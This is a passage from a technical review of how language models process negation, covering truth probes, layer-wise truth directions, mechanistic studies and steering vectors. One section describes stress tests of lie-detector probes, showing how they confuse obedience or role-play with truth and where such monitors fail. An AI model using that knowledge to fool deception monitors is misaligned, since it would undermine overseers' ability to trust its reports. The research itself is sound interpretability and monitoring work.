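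| g, by far | Nearly parallel | Succeeds |

Qwen2.5-1.5B falls between the top two rows. The cosine between its two directions was −0.42, so s was longer than g and the affirmative direction had to invert on negated statements.

### Larger models transfer better

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that how well a truth probe works on negations depends mainly on the language model and much less on the type of probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. Three of the probes were linear, and the fourth was a multi-layer network like Azaria and Mitchell's.

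| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four kinds of probe gave almost the same results, so more flexible probes brought no benefit. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes were not creating the truth direction themselves.

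Bao and colleagues did not use TTPD. They expected it to have little advantage in capable models, where the affirmative and general directions are closer together. When they tried it on one question-answering dataset, it behaved much like the difference in means.

The table makes the transfer look more complete than it was. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which requires only that β be slightly larger than α. They also probed each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, or 13 in the instruction-trained version. A different layer might have changed the count, so the table mixes the effects of a model's ability and the choice of layer. However, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers and were probed at about the same depth,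 so the gap between them suggests that the newer model handles negation better or at an earlier layer.

They also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe transferred in Llama-3.1-8B, though less well for "or" than for "and" on three of the six topics. Here too, an AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline. In Marks and Tegmark's version of this task, each half of an "and" statement is true about 71% of the time, so that half of the combined statements are true. A probe that used only the second half would label all the true combinations as true, along with 41% of the false ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. A probe must score well above 0.79 to show that it detects the truth of the combined statement.

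### The truth direction changes from layer to layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi repeated the negation test at every layer. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained a linear probe on activations at the final full stop of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested it on negated statements about cities.

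From layer 4 onward, the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was shrinking.

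These shares fit the formula for β − α. Variance grows with the square of a vector's length, so the polarity-sensitive vector was roughly twice as long as the general one at layer 7. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore invert on negated ones at that layer. At layer 12 the two vectors were about equally long. The fit is approximate because Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression instead of the difference in means.

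Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in plots of LLaMA-2-13B's activations. In early layers, the directions separating true from false were opposite for affirmative and negated city statements. They were then at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. These three stages correspond to the rows of the table of lengths above, from top to bottom.

Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-directional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how models represent truth. On this account, the model first computes whether Paris and France belong together. It then combines the result with "not" to get the truth of the whole statement, and for a few layers both results are about equally prominent. Later layers keep mainly the combined result.

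The order makes sense because a model must estimate whether the base proposition is true before it can reverse that estimate. The order also explains why a probe trained only on negated statements does well in early layers. Every statement in its training data contains "not", so the probe only has to label a statement as true when the layer represents its base proposition as false. High accuracy on only affirmative or only negated statements is therefore no evidence that the layer has processed the negation.

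But the transition doesn't always finish by the middle of a model. The small Qwen model still showed an inversion at layer 14 of 28, a layer chosen because it did well on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes used layers 52 and above of LLaMA-30B, which has 60, and mostly scored below 50% on negated statements. Their probes were nonlinear, their statements were more varied and the model was older, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that using a late layer doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on negated statements.

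Like Bürger and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues found the general direction at layer 12, where a probe trained on both polarities could use it. The two groups disagree only about how far the finding extends to other layers. Training on both polarities gives more layers to choose from, while anyone limited to affirmative training data should test the probe on negated statements at each candidate layer.

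### How general is the general direction?

A direction that works for "is" and "is not" may still fail when the topic or format changes. The best evidence that a direction generalizes broadly is successful transfer to new tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that this variety improved results on unseen tasks. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts also worked on exam questions and trivia. On the exam questions, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on other questions from the same exams. On one set of trivia questions, 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of the answers that a truth probe accepted.

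Other experiments found less agreement between tasks. Azizian (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reports that truth directions from different tasks are unrelated and that mixing probes or tasks doesn't help, probably because activations from different tasks form separate clusters. Azizian studies whether the model's own answers are correct, whereas Bürger studies whether a given statement is true, so both results could hold. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer ones.

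True and false may not be opposite ends of one line, in which case a negation that turns a true statement into a false one does more than change the sign of a single coordinate. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted one direction for "is true" and another for "is false". Averaged over 16 models, the cosine between them was greater than −1, the value for exact opposites, and the gap was larger for the method that transferred better.

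A probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists, because a probe trained on one task usually picks up a mixture of what is common to all tasks and what is specific to that one. For example, a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes g and s. A probe that transfers may still contain a task-specific part, since it only needs to give more weight to the common part.

### Instructions change the direction

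Asking the model to judge a statement changes the direction that separates true from false. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, including negated ones, the probes from the two formats were almost at right angles in some layers. Probes trained on plain statements lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when the question was present.

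Different wordings of the instruction, however, produced similar directions. Instructions also helped some probes generalize. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to plain statements about cities without instructions, but with them it reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, their negations and pairs joined by "and". Probes trained on simple facts still failed on harder counting tasks.

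Extra words in the prompt don't explain the change by themselves. When Poulis and colleagues put the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright" before the statement, the direction shifted less and transfer didn't improve. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the probes stayed close to those from plain statements, perhaps because the model computes a verdict only when it has to output one next.

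In deployment, a monitor will usually process statements that nobody has asked the model to judge true or false. Results from prompts that request this judgment may overstate how well the monitor would work.

### Probes that know about "not" can still mistake obedience for truth

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, September 2026) is the harshest test of truth probes. It tests eight earlier probes, including two trained on affirmative and negated facts, following Marks, Tegmark and Bürger. One uses plain statements, and the other uses statements that the model makes in a chat.

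Most of the tests involved characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some in character. They placed the true and the false answers after the same description of the character, so that a probe couldn't use the description to tell them apart. A probe counts as right if it agrees with what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

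Three further tests each separate truth from something that often accompanies it. In one, earlier examples make the false answer more likely. In another, a character privately believes something false. In the third, the model is told to answer in square brackets. For the question 7 + 6, the correct answer "(13)" breaks this instruction, while the wrong answer "[11]" follows it. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

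| Probe | Playing a character | False answer more likely | Character's false belief | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated facts, plain | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Affirmative and negated facts, in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results in the last column are nearly complete inversions, although both older probes were trained on many negations. The arithmetic is the same as for "not". Let c be +1 if an answer follows the instruction and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose the probe's score is β·t + α·c. In the chat probe's training examples, the model is told to state a fact, so only true statements follow the instruction, and t always equals c. In the bracket test c = −t, and the score becomes t(β − α). An AUROC near 0 means the probe responded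 more strongly to whether the answer followed the instruction than to whether it was true.

The new probe is also linear and is trained on simple facts and their negations. Its designers added yes-or-no questions that the model has been told to answer wrongly, so only false answers follow the instruction. They also added a third topic and read the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn. In all three models, the new probe's AUROC stayed above 0.9 on the answers given in character.

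Its perfect scores on the three special tests are less impressive than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove the confusions those tests check for. They expect to find other confusions. In Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three special tests, but its AUROC fell to 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same description of a character.

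The largest models in any of these studies have 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion, and the stress tests used models with 27, 31 and 70 billion. Results from Bao and from Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent truth more consistently between statements and their negations, but nobody has tested this on the strongest models of 2026, whose activations outside researchers can't read.

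## How a language model builds the meaning of "not Y"

Layer-by-layer truth probes show at which layer the effect of "not" appears in a model's activations, but not how the model produces it. To study how, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, switched off parts of open models and observed how the answers changed. The models had to supply the next word after prompts of the form "X that is not Y is", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

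A model can answer many factual prompts by adding up clues. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "Colosseum" raises the scores of words connected with Italy, "country" raises the scores of countries, and "Italy" benefits from both. "Not" can't work this way. It can apply to any property, so it doesn't favour any particular answer by itself. Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might handle it:

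- Suppression: the model promotes words that fit X, such as "dog" and "frog" for animals, then lowers the scores of those with property Y.
- Construction: the model first builds a new representation of "not Y", which then promotes suitable answers. For example, "not gas" becomes a vector that promotes "solid" and "liquid".

A language model could handle "not Y" by representing what the phrase means, or only by suppressing words related to Y. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from different tokens. Earlier research had found heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, which favoured suppression. The distinction matters for probes because a model that only suppresses could avoid "frog" without representing what "not an amphibian" means, and a probe for that meaning would then have nothing to detect.

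### Models react to "not" but still answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, for a total of 648 pairs of prompts. The affirmative version of the amphibian prompt has "indeed" in place of "not". Each version has its own correct answer, which is "frog" for the affirmative amphibian prompt and "dog" for the negated one. The model is counted as correct on the negated prompt if it gives "dog" a higher logit (the raw score that it converts into a probability) than "frog".

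They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" shifts the scores in the right direction. A model can be sensitive and still wrong, as these invented logits show:

| Prompt | "dog" | "frog" | "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 8 | 9 | −1 |

"Not" has moved the difference five points towards "dog", but "frog" still wins.

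The six models tested, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, got 92 to 97% of the affirmative prompts right but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Their sensitivity was 95 to 98%. High sensitivity is easy to reach, since even a tiny shift counts, but it rules out that the models simply ignore "not".

Zhou and colleagues argue that an accuracy near 50% comes from two processes with opposite effects, rather than from guessing. They tested saved versions of one model, OLMo-2, from different points in its training. Although the model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage, its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, which guessing alone would not cause. Accuracy then recovered and levelled off.

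### Attention sinking and the shortcut

To find the opposing process, Zhou and colleagues used a method they call attention sinking. It lets a token attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, a start marker with no information about the sentence. The layer's attention still runs but brings in nothing from the other words. Attention heads that aren't contributing anything useful tend to attend to the first token anyway, so this should disturb the model less than deleting the attention output. In these six models, 64 to 80% of the last token's attention already went to itself and the first token.

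Zhou and colleagues sank the attention in every layer from a starting layer through the last, and tried each possible starting layer. The table gives the best result for each model.

| Model | Negated prompts right, normal model | With late attention sunk | Sunk from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
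| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |

Removing information made all six models more accurate. Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' errors to shortcut attention heads, which promote words associated with Y, such as "frog" for "amphibian", whether or not the prompt negates Y. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut can't explain every error.

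A similar conflict arises when a prompt forbids a word. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled attention heads one at a time after instructions such as "do not mention" a given word. Some heads lowered the forbidden word's probability and others raised it. The strongest heads of both kinds were in the middle layers. Typically, 15 to 20 heads out of more than 1,000 accounted for at least 80% of the rise.

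### From "not gas" to "solid" in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues then traced the process that handles negation correctly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. It begins at the last token of Y, where attention in early layers brings in information about "not". They reduced the activations there to their two main directions of variation and fitted a linear classifier to separate negated from affirmative prompts. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on unseen prompts.

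This classifier shows only that the model has marked Y as negated. It might just be detecting whether the earlier word was "not" or "indeed". Zhou and colleagues think the activation at this point may be roughly a vector for "not" plus a vector for Y. If it were exactly this sum, then by the XOR proof no linear probe at this position could sort both affirmative and negated phrases into safe and unsafe.

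The next step happens at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. Zhou and colleagues sank the attention there in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply around layer 14, rose around layer 17, where the shortcut is strongest, and barely changed in much later layers. Replacing the attention outputs with those from the affirmative prompt pointed to the same middle layers. Sinking is the cleaner test because it adds nothing from another prompt, so a lost answer must be due to missing information.

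*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also found the most influential heads in the middle of a much smaller model, in layers 4 to 6. Disabling them weakened the model's response to negation on the paper's own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside dataset, so the heads' location is better established than their function.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the middle layers pass on. This technique applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate vector to list the words that the vector promotes or suppresses. For prompts containing "not gas", the attention output promoted "solid". For "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for places not near the ocean it promoted "inland". When Y was "Europe", the output suppressed words such as "Europeans".

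Later layers turn this meaning into specific answers, mostly through the MLPs (small networks that process each token separately) in layers 17 to 25. Zhou and colleagues split the MLPs' outputs into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. On a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For "not biodegradable", another promoted "plastic" and "litter". They inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts but could interpret only 13 features, spread over 8 prompts. In the other cases, the features made no sense or the autoencoder reproduced the output too poorly.

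### How common are construction and suppression?

Zhou and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to label the logit-lens results. For each negated prompt, they gave it the ten words that the attention output promoted most in each of layers 10 to 18. They asked it to pick out opposites of Y, properties incompatible with Y and concepts that strongly imply "not Y", and to leave out doubtful cases. It found at least one such word for more than 80% of the prompts. In the same way, it found words related to Y among the most suppressed words for more than 30% of the prompts. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14.

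Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both mechanisms and relies more on construction. The percentages support this less strongly than they seem to, because a single match among 90 words counts, and many more words are compatible with "not Y" than are closely related to Y. For example, the labelling instructions list "commercial" and "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues also describe labelling only negated prompts, so it is unclear how often a word like "solid" would appear for a prompt about gases without negation. Still, chance matches should be about equally common in every layer, so the peak at layer 14, where sinking attention does the most damage, suggests that many of the matches are real.

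*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found more suppression. It used 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" as the negations. One negated question is "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. When models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these repeats may be reasonable, since a reader could take the negated question for a typing error.

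In Gemma 3-12B, the model Yoon and colleagues studied most closely, "not" affects the last token mainly through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". It shifts the last token's activation in nearly the same direction across questions, with an average cosine of 0.85 between an individual shift and the mean shift. When they subtracted the mean shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. They call this direction the negation signal, and it seems to make later layers produce a different answer without specifying which one. But at a cosine of 0.85, roughly a quarter of a shift's squared length lies outside the mean direction, and that part could carry information specific to the question.

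Later layers then retrieve "Madrid" less strongly and promote a default answer such as "Paris". These defaults stay much the same whichever city the question excludes, so the model repeats the excluded city more often when that city is one of its defaults. Yoon and colleagues also doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 important neurons. This lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.3 and that of the alternative by 1.1, so the neurons worked mainly by suppression.

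The two groups agree more about where negation acts. In the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the negation signal had its largest effect at layer 13, counting from zero, and almost none at layer 24. The groups may disagree about the mechanism partly because they asked different questions. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar alternatives, solid and liquid, that a model can represent, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities that have little in common. If that explanation is right, a model might construct a meaning for "not poisonous" but handle "not the red button" mostly by suppression.

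Zhou and colleagues blame failures on a competing shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues find that the correction is often too weak. In Gemma, one attention head normally directs about 37% of its attention to words like "Spain" that identify the answer. Under negation, this fell to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17% when it repeated its original answer. Training the model to amplify its own response to negation raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on one set of questions, and from 47% to 85% on five sets it had not trained on. Both explanations could be right, since a shortcut can more easily override a weak correction.

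### A marker of "not" is not a negated meaning

A probe that detects "not" gives the same output for "not poisonous" and "not edible", although one describes something safe and the other something dangerous. To read the meaning of the phrase, a probe must use an activation in which the model has combined "not" with the word it negates. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* reports a similar detector in each of three models, a single sparse feature that controls negation and responds selectively to negated sentences, whatever they negate.

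The table sets out what three linear probes should find in Llama-3.1-8B when it reads about a material that is "not a gas".

| Where the probe reads | Probe for "not" | Probe for "gas" | Probe for "solid or liquid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At "gas", in the first layers | Improves quickly | High score | Probably fails |
| At "gas", from about layer 4 | Almost perfect | High score | Fails if the activation is only "not" plus "gas" |
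| At the last token, near layer 14 | Probably works | Lower score if the model suppresses "gas" | Has its best chance |
| At the last token, from about layer 17 | Probably works | Score may rise again because of the shortcut | May work, but competes with the shortcut |

Zhou and colleagues measured only the probe for "not", and only at Y. The other entries are predictions based on their interventions and on the logit lens, which shows how a vector affects the model's output, not how well a trained probe could read that vector.

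An experiment with prohibitions supports the prediction for "gas". In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect 17 concepts, such as knives and white bears, and applied them to prompts that requested the concept, prohibited it or left it out. At the concept's own tokens in layer 16, the average score was 0.90 for requests, 0.83 for prohibitions and 0.26 for prompts that left the concept out. At the last token, the effect of a prohibition peaked in the first few layers and then faded.

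Ramnauth and Scassellati stress that "Do not mention knives" differs from "not a knife", and they did not test whether the model uses the information their probes detect. But their results show that a high probe score at the negated word does not indicate that the model has failed to process the "not". A probe applied to the word "gas" may be detecting only the topic.

The tests of construction also leave out much of ordinary negation. Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit negators, not words like "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". Their prompts are short, and the negated phrase follows soon after the negator, so a model could do well by marking whatever comes next as negated, without working out how far the negation extends. None of their contrasts resembles "not certain to hurt a child" and "certain not to hurt a child", which differ only in scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto extracted vectors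 that worked far better for finding a negating word than for finding its scope, which is a reason to expect that such contrasts would be harder.

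## Why subtracting a concept differs from negating it

Someone who wants a model to write less about danger can subtract a "danger" steering vector from its activations. This differs from adding "not" to a sentence, which keeps the subject and reverses the claim about it. Subtraction may change the subject, the mood or the claim, depending on how researchers made the vector.

### Four results of steering against a concept

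Suppose we subtract a danger vector from a model's activations, and a user asks about using a charcoal grill in the living room. At least four kinds of answer would contain "less danger".

| Result | Invented answer | What happens to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "It's a wonderfully safe way to cook!" | The answer expresses safety instead |
| Absence | "Light the coals, wait 20 minutes and add the food." | Danger plays no part in the answer |
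| Silence | "I'd cook in the garden." | The answer takes danger into account without mentioning it |
| Denial | "Grilling in the living room is not dangerous." | The answer names danger and says there is none |

The user needed a warning about carbon monoxide. The silent answer at least gives good advice, but the other three could kill someone.

Subtracting a concept may not produce a denial, as a toy calculation shows. Each text gets three scores, for how much it is about danger, whether it affirms danger (+1) or denies it (−1), and how cheerful it is.

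| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| Warning: "Grilling here is dangerous." | (1, 1, −1) |
| Denial: "Grilling here is not dangerous." | (1, −1, 0) |
| Small talk: "What a lovely day for a barbecue!" | (0, 0, 1) |

Suppose researchers make the danger vector by subtracting small talk from warnings, which gives (1, 1, −2). Subtracting this vector from a warning leaves (0, 0, 1), which is cheerful small talk. If the user had asked about grilling in the garden, denying the danger would have been more useful than small talk. For a question about grilling in the living room, the warning was already the right answer, and steering removed it.

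If the researchers had compared warnings with denials, the vector would have been (0, 2, −1), and subtracting it from a warning would have given the denial. A difference in means points from the comparison texts to the texts with the concept, so subtracting it moves the model towards whichever comparison texts were used. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of texts often also differ in length, grammar or answer format, and that the vector may encode those differences.

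For sentiment, the comparison texts usually express the opposite feeling. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), adding a positive-minus-negative vector gave a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones. Adding the reversed vector gave 0.21 and 0.72. Subtracting positive feeling therefore promoted negative feeling, even though a user might have wanted neutral text.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that reliably point towards texts with a concept, but suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes a side effect of steering, in which adding a vector moves probability to words unrelated to the concept.

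To get absence, a method has to stop at zero. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use this operation to suppress a concept with direction w:

h′ = h − (ReLU(h·w) / |w|²) w

This is Widdows's projection, except that it removes the part along w only if that part is positive. The table compares it with subtracting a fixed amount, for a w of length 1.

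| Reading along w | After subtracting 5w | After removing the positive part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| −2 | −7 | −2 |

Subtracting a danger direction pushes even a text unrelated to danger far towards the opposite side, while removing the text's component along that direction leaves it unchanged. Wu and colleagues trained a direction w so that the model is more likely to give an answer without the concept once the component along w is removed. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this suppression withstood adversarial prompts that defeated written instructions to avoid the concept. The method worked well here for keeping a concept out of an answer, but its training data contain no denials, and it isn't designed to make a model say that something is false.

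### Adding and removing "not" with one vector

Researchers need pairs of texts that differ only in negation to steer a model towards a denial. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues built such pairs in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. One English pair is "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each language, they used 150 pairs to find the direction, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test. No tested verb or adjective appears in more than one group.

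They asked six open models to translate the sentences, from English into Vietnamese or from the other languages into English. For each model, they computed the average difference between activations in negated and affirmative sentences at the negated word, such as "finish". They then added a multiple of this vector to every token of an affirmative sentence, or subtracted it from every token of a negated one, at a single layer in roughly the first half of the model.

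Nguyen and colleagues counted a translation as a success only if its polarity changed, it was in the right language, it wasn't broken or repetitive, and the rest of its content stayed the same. To check the content, they compared the output with the model's ordinary translation of the opposite sentence. They left out sentences whose negation the model mistranslated without steering. The table gives the percentage of successes for adding a negation, then for removing one.

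| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 74 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |

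Random vectors of the same length typically added no negations and removed them in at most 8% of cases. The rates for adding negation are therefore the stronger evidence, since a random disturbance can apparently remove a "not" but is unlikely to add one.

The vectors also work across languages. The English vector added negation in 48 to 100% of cases and removed it in 77 to 99%, depending on the model and language. French vectors were the weakest at adding negation to Vietnamese sentences, at 45 to 81%. When three of the models translated Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to find the vector, the English vector still worked at least 86% of the time.

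Vectors from different languages had cosines of 0.48 to 0.82. For the two larger Gemma models, Nguyen and colleagues first set one coordinate to zero, because it made up 84 to 93% of the vectors' squared length and raised their average cosine from about 0.65 to 0.96. Removing it hardly affected steering, so a high cosine between two steering vectors can come from a coordinate unrelated to the concept.

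Nguyen and colleagues also steered three models, each with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, the feature added or removed negation at least 91% of the time in all four languages. Llama's feature was less reliable and removed only 57% of Vietnamese negations. Gemma's feature responds mainly to the negating word, Llama's responds to words in a negated context, and Qwen's responds to both. Most of the other features they tried gave little control.

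Being able to detect negation was also not enough to control it. Linear probes could separate negated from affirmative sentences perfectly in the middle layers, but steering worked well over a much narrower range of layers.

### Where the scope came from

The last test used 216 longer sentences from a standard translation dataset, such as "Schneider testified via videolink from a USAF base in his homeland". The English vector from the short pairs added negation to 91 to 95% of them in Gemma 3 4B, 84 to 88% in Qwen3.5 9B and 58 to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing negation was again easier. A language model scored the outputs, and human annotators who checked Gemma's agreed with the scores in 94% of cases. Nearly all the disagreements were over outputs that the model scored as successes and the humans rejected, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

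For these sentences, Nguyen and colleagues marked the words of the main clause and steered only there. They had also filtered out negated versions with ambiguous scope and sentences with verbs like "think" and "believe", where "I don't think it's safe" usually means "I think it isn't safe". The short sentences have only one clause. This design suggests that the vector added the negation, but the researchers set its scope by choosing which words to steer. They report no test in which the model had to determine by itself which of two clauses to negate.

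The pill sentences would be a harder test because "certain to hurt a child" can be negated as either "not certain to hurt a child" or "certain not to hurt a child". Adding the vector to the whole phrase doesn't specify which one to produce. Adding it only at "certain" or only at "hurt" might, but nobody seems to have tried.

Adding or subtracting the vector also sets a sentence's polarity instead of reversing it. Nguyen and colleagues added it to affirmative sentences and subtracted it from negated ones, so they had to know each sentence's polarity beforehand. A "not" operator, like the reflection in the theories of vector meaning, would reverse both kinds of sentence in the same way.

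These results are consistent with the proof that a constant shift cannot reverse every truth value, because that proof allows a constant shift in polarity. The effect extends beyond the word "not" in the output. In 44 cases, models had translated a negated Chinese phrase with an English word such as "unwilling" or "dissatisfied", and subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68% of them. But translating a sentence doesn't require knowing whether it is true, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vector would change a model's beliefs or its judgment of a risk.

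### Vectors made from "do not" instructions

A prohibition such as "do not mention the price" is an instruction to stay silent about something, or to take any action except one, and does not deny any claim. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), the instruction to put any food except the chips on a plate comes with one excluded action and a set of permitted ones, such as serving the hamburger or the fries. Serving the chips therefore has no single opposite that a vector could point to.

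In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tried to turn written instructions into vectors. They ran a model on requests with and without an instruction and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. When the instruction was to include a given word, 20 examples were enough to make a vector that raised the word's frequency.

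The same method failed for prohibitions. Vectors from instructions like "ensure the word does not appear in the answer" increased the probability of the forbidden word. Stolfo and colleagues therefore subtracted the vector for including the word, which made it appear significantly less often. In one example, a user asked for the steps of a software procedure in an answer that didn't use the word "step". The model wrote "By following these steps" without steering and "By following this comprehensive guide" with steering. The steered answer still provided a guide to the procedure, so the subtraction had removed the word but not the idea.

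This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of "do X" and "do not do X" vectors. Stolfo and colleagues don't report the angle between the two, and there seems to be no published measurement of it. A simple model would explain their result. Let m be the effect of naming the word and c the effect of requiring it:

include = m + c

exclude = m − c

Suppose the vector for "do X" is m + c and the vector for "do not do X" is m − c, where m and c each make the word for X more likely. Subtracting the first vector adds −m − c, and both parts make the word less likely. Adding the second vector adds m − c, which makes the word more likely if m has the larger effect. If m and c are at right angles and m is longer, the two vectors point in broadly similar directions. Half the difference between them is c, which might make a better steering vector than either.

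The model is speculative, but it fits Ramnauth and Scassellati's finding that a concept's own tokens get almost the same probe score whether a prompt requests or prohibits the concept. Anyone with an open language model could test it by measuring the angle.

### Why models do what they were told to avoid

Written prohibitions can fail for a similar reason. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) notes that naming a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt forbids it. Mann and colleagues tested nine open models for this rebound with 5,000 prompts that said "do not mention" a word and then continued with other text. The forbidden word was most likely soon after the instruction, especially when the intervening text was on a related topic. Only GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. However, the main comparison is with the same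 instruction followed by much longer text, so part of the effect may come from the model having read the word recently.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, instead compared prompts with and without an instruction to avoid the obvious answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, for example by naming the capital of France. When the model would have given the obvious answer less than 20% of the time without the instruction, it still gave that answer in 5% of samples when instructed to avoid it. When it would have given the obvious answer at least 80% of the time, it still did so in 44% of samples.

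Among the prompts with the strongest pull, the prohibition lowered the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed, but only 0.19 when it didn't. It raised the probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so most failures came from weak suppression rather than rebound. Rana traced the difference to the last six of the model's 28 layers. The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this doesn't explain the failures.

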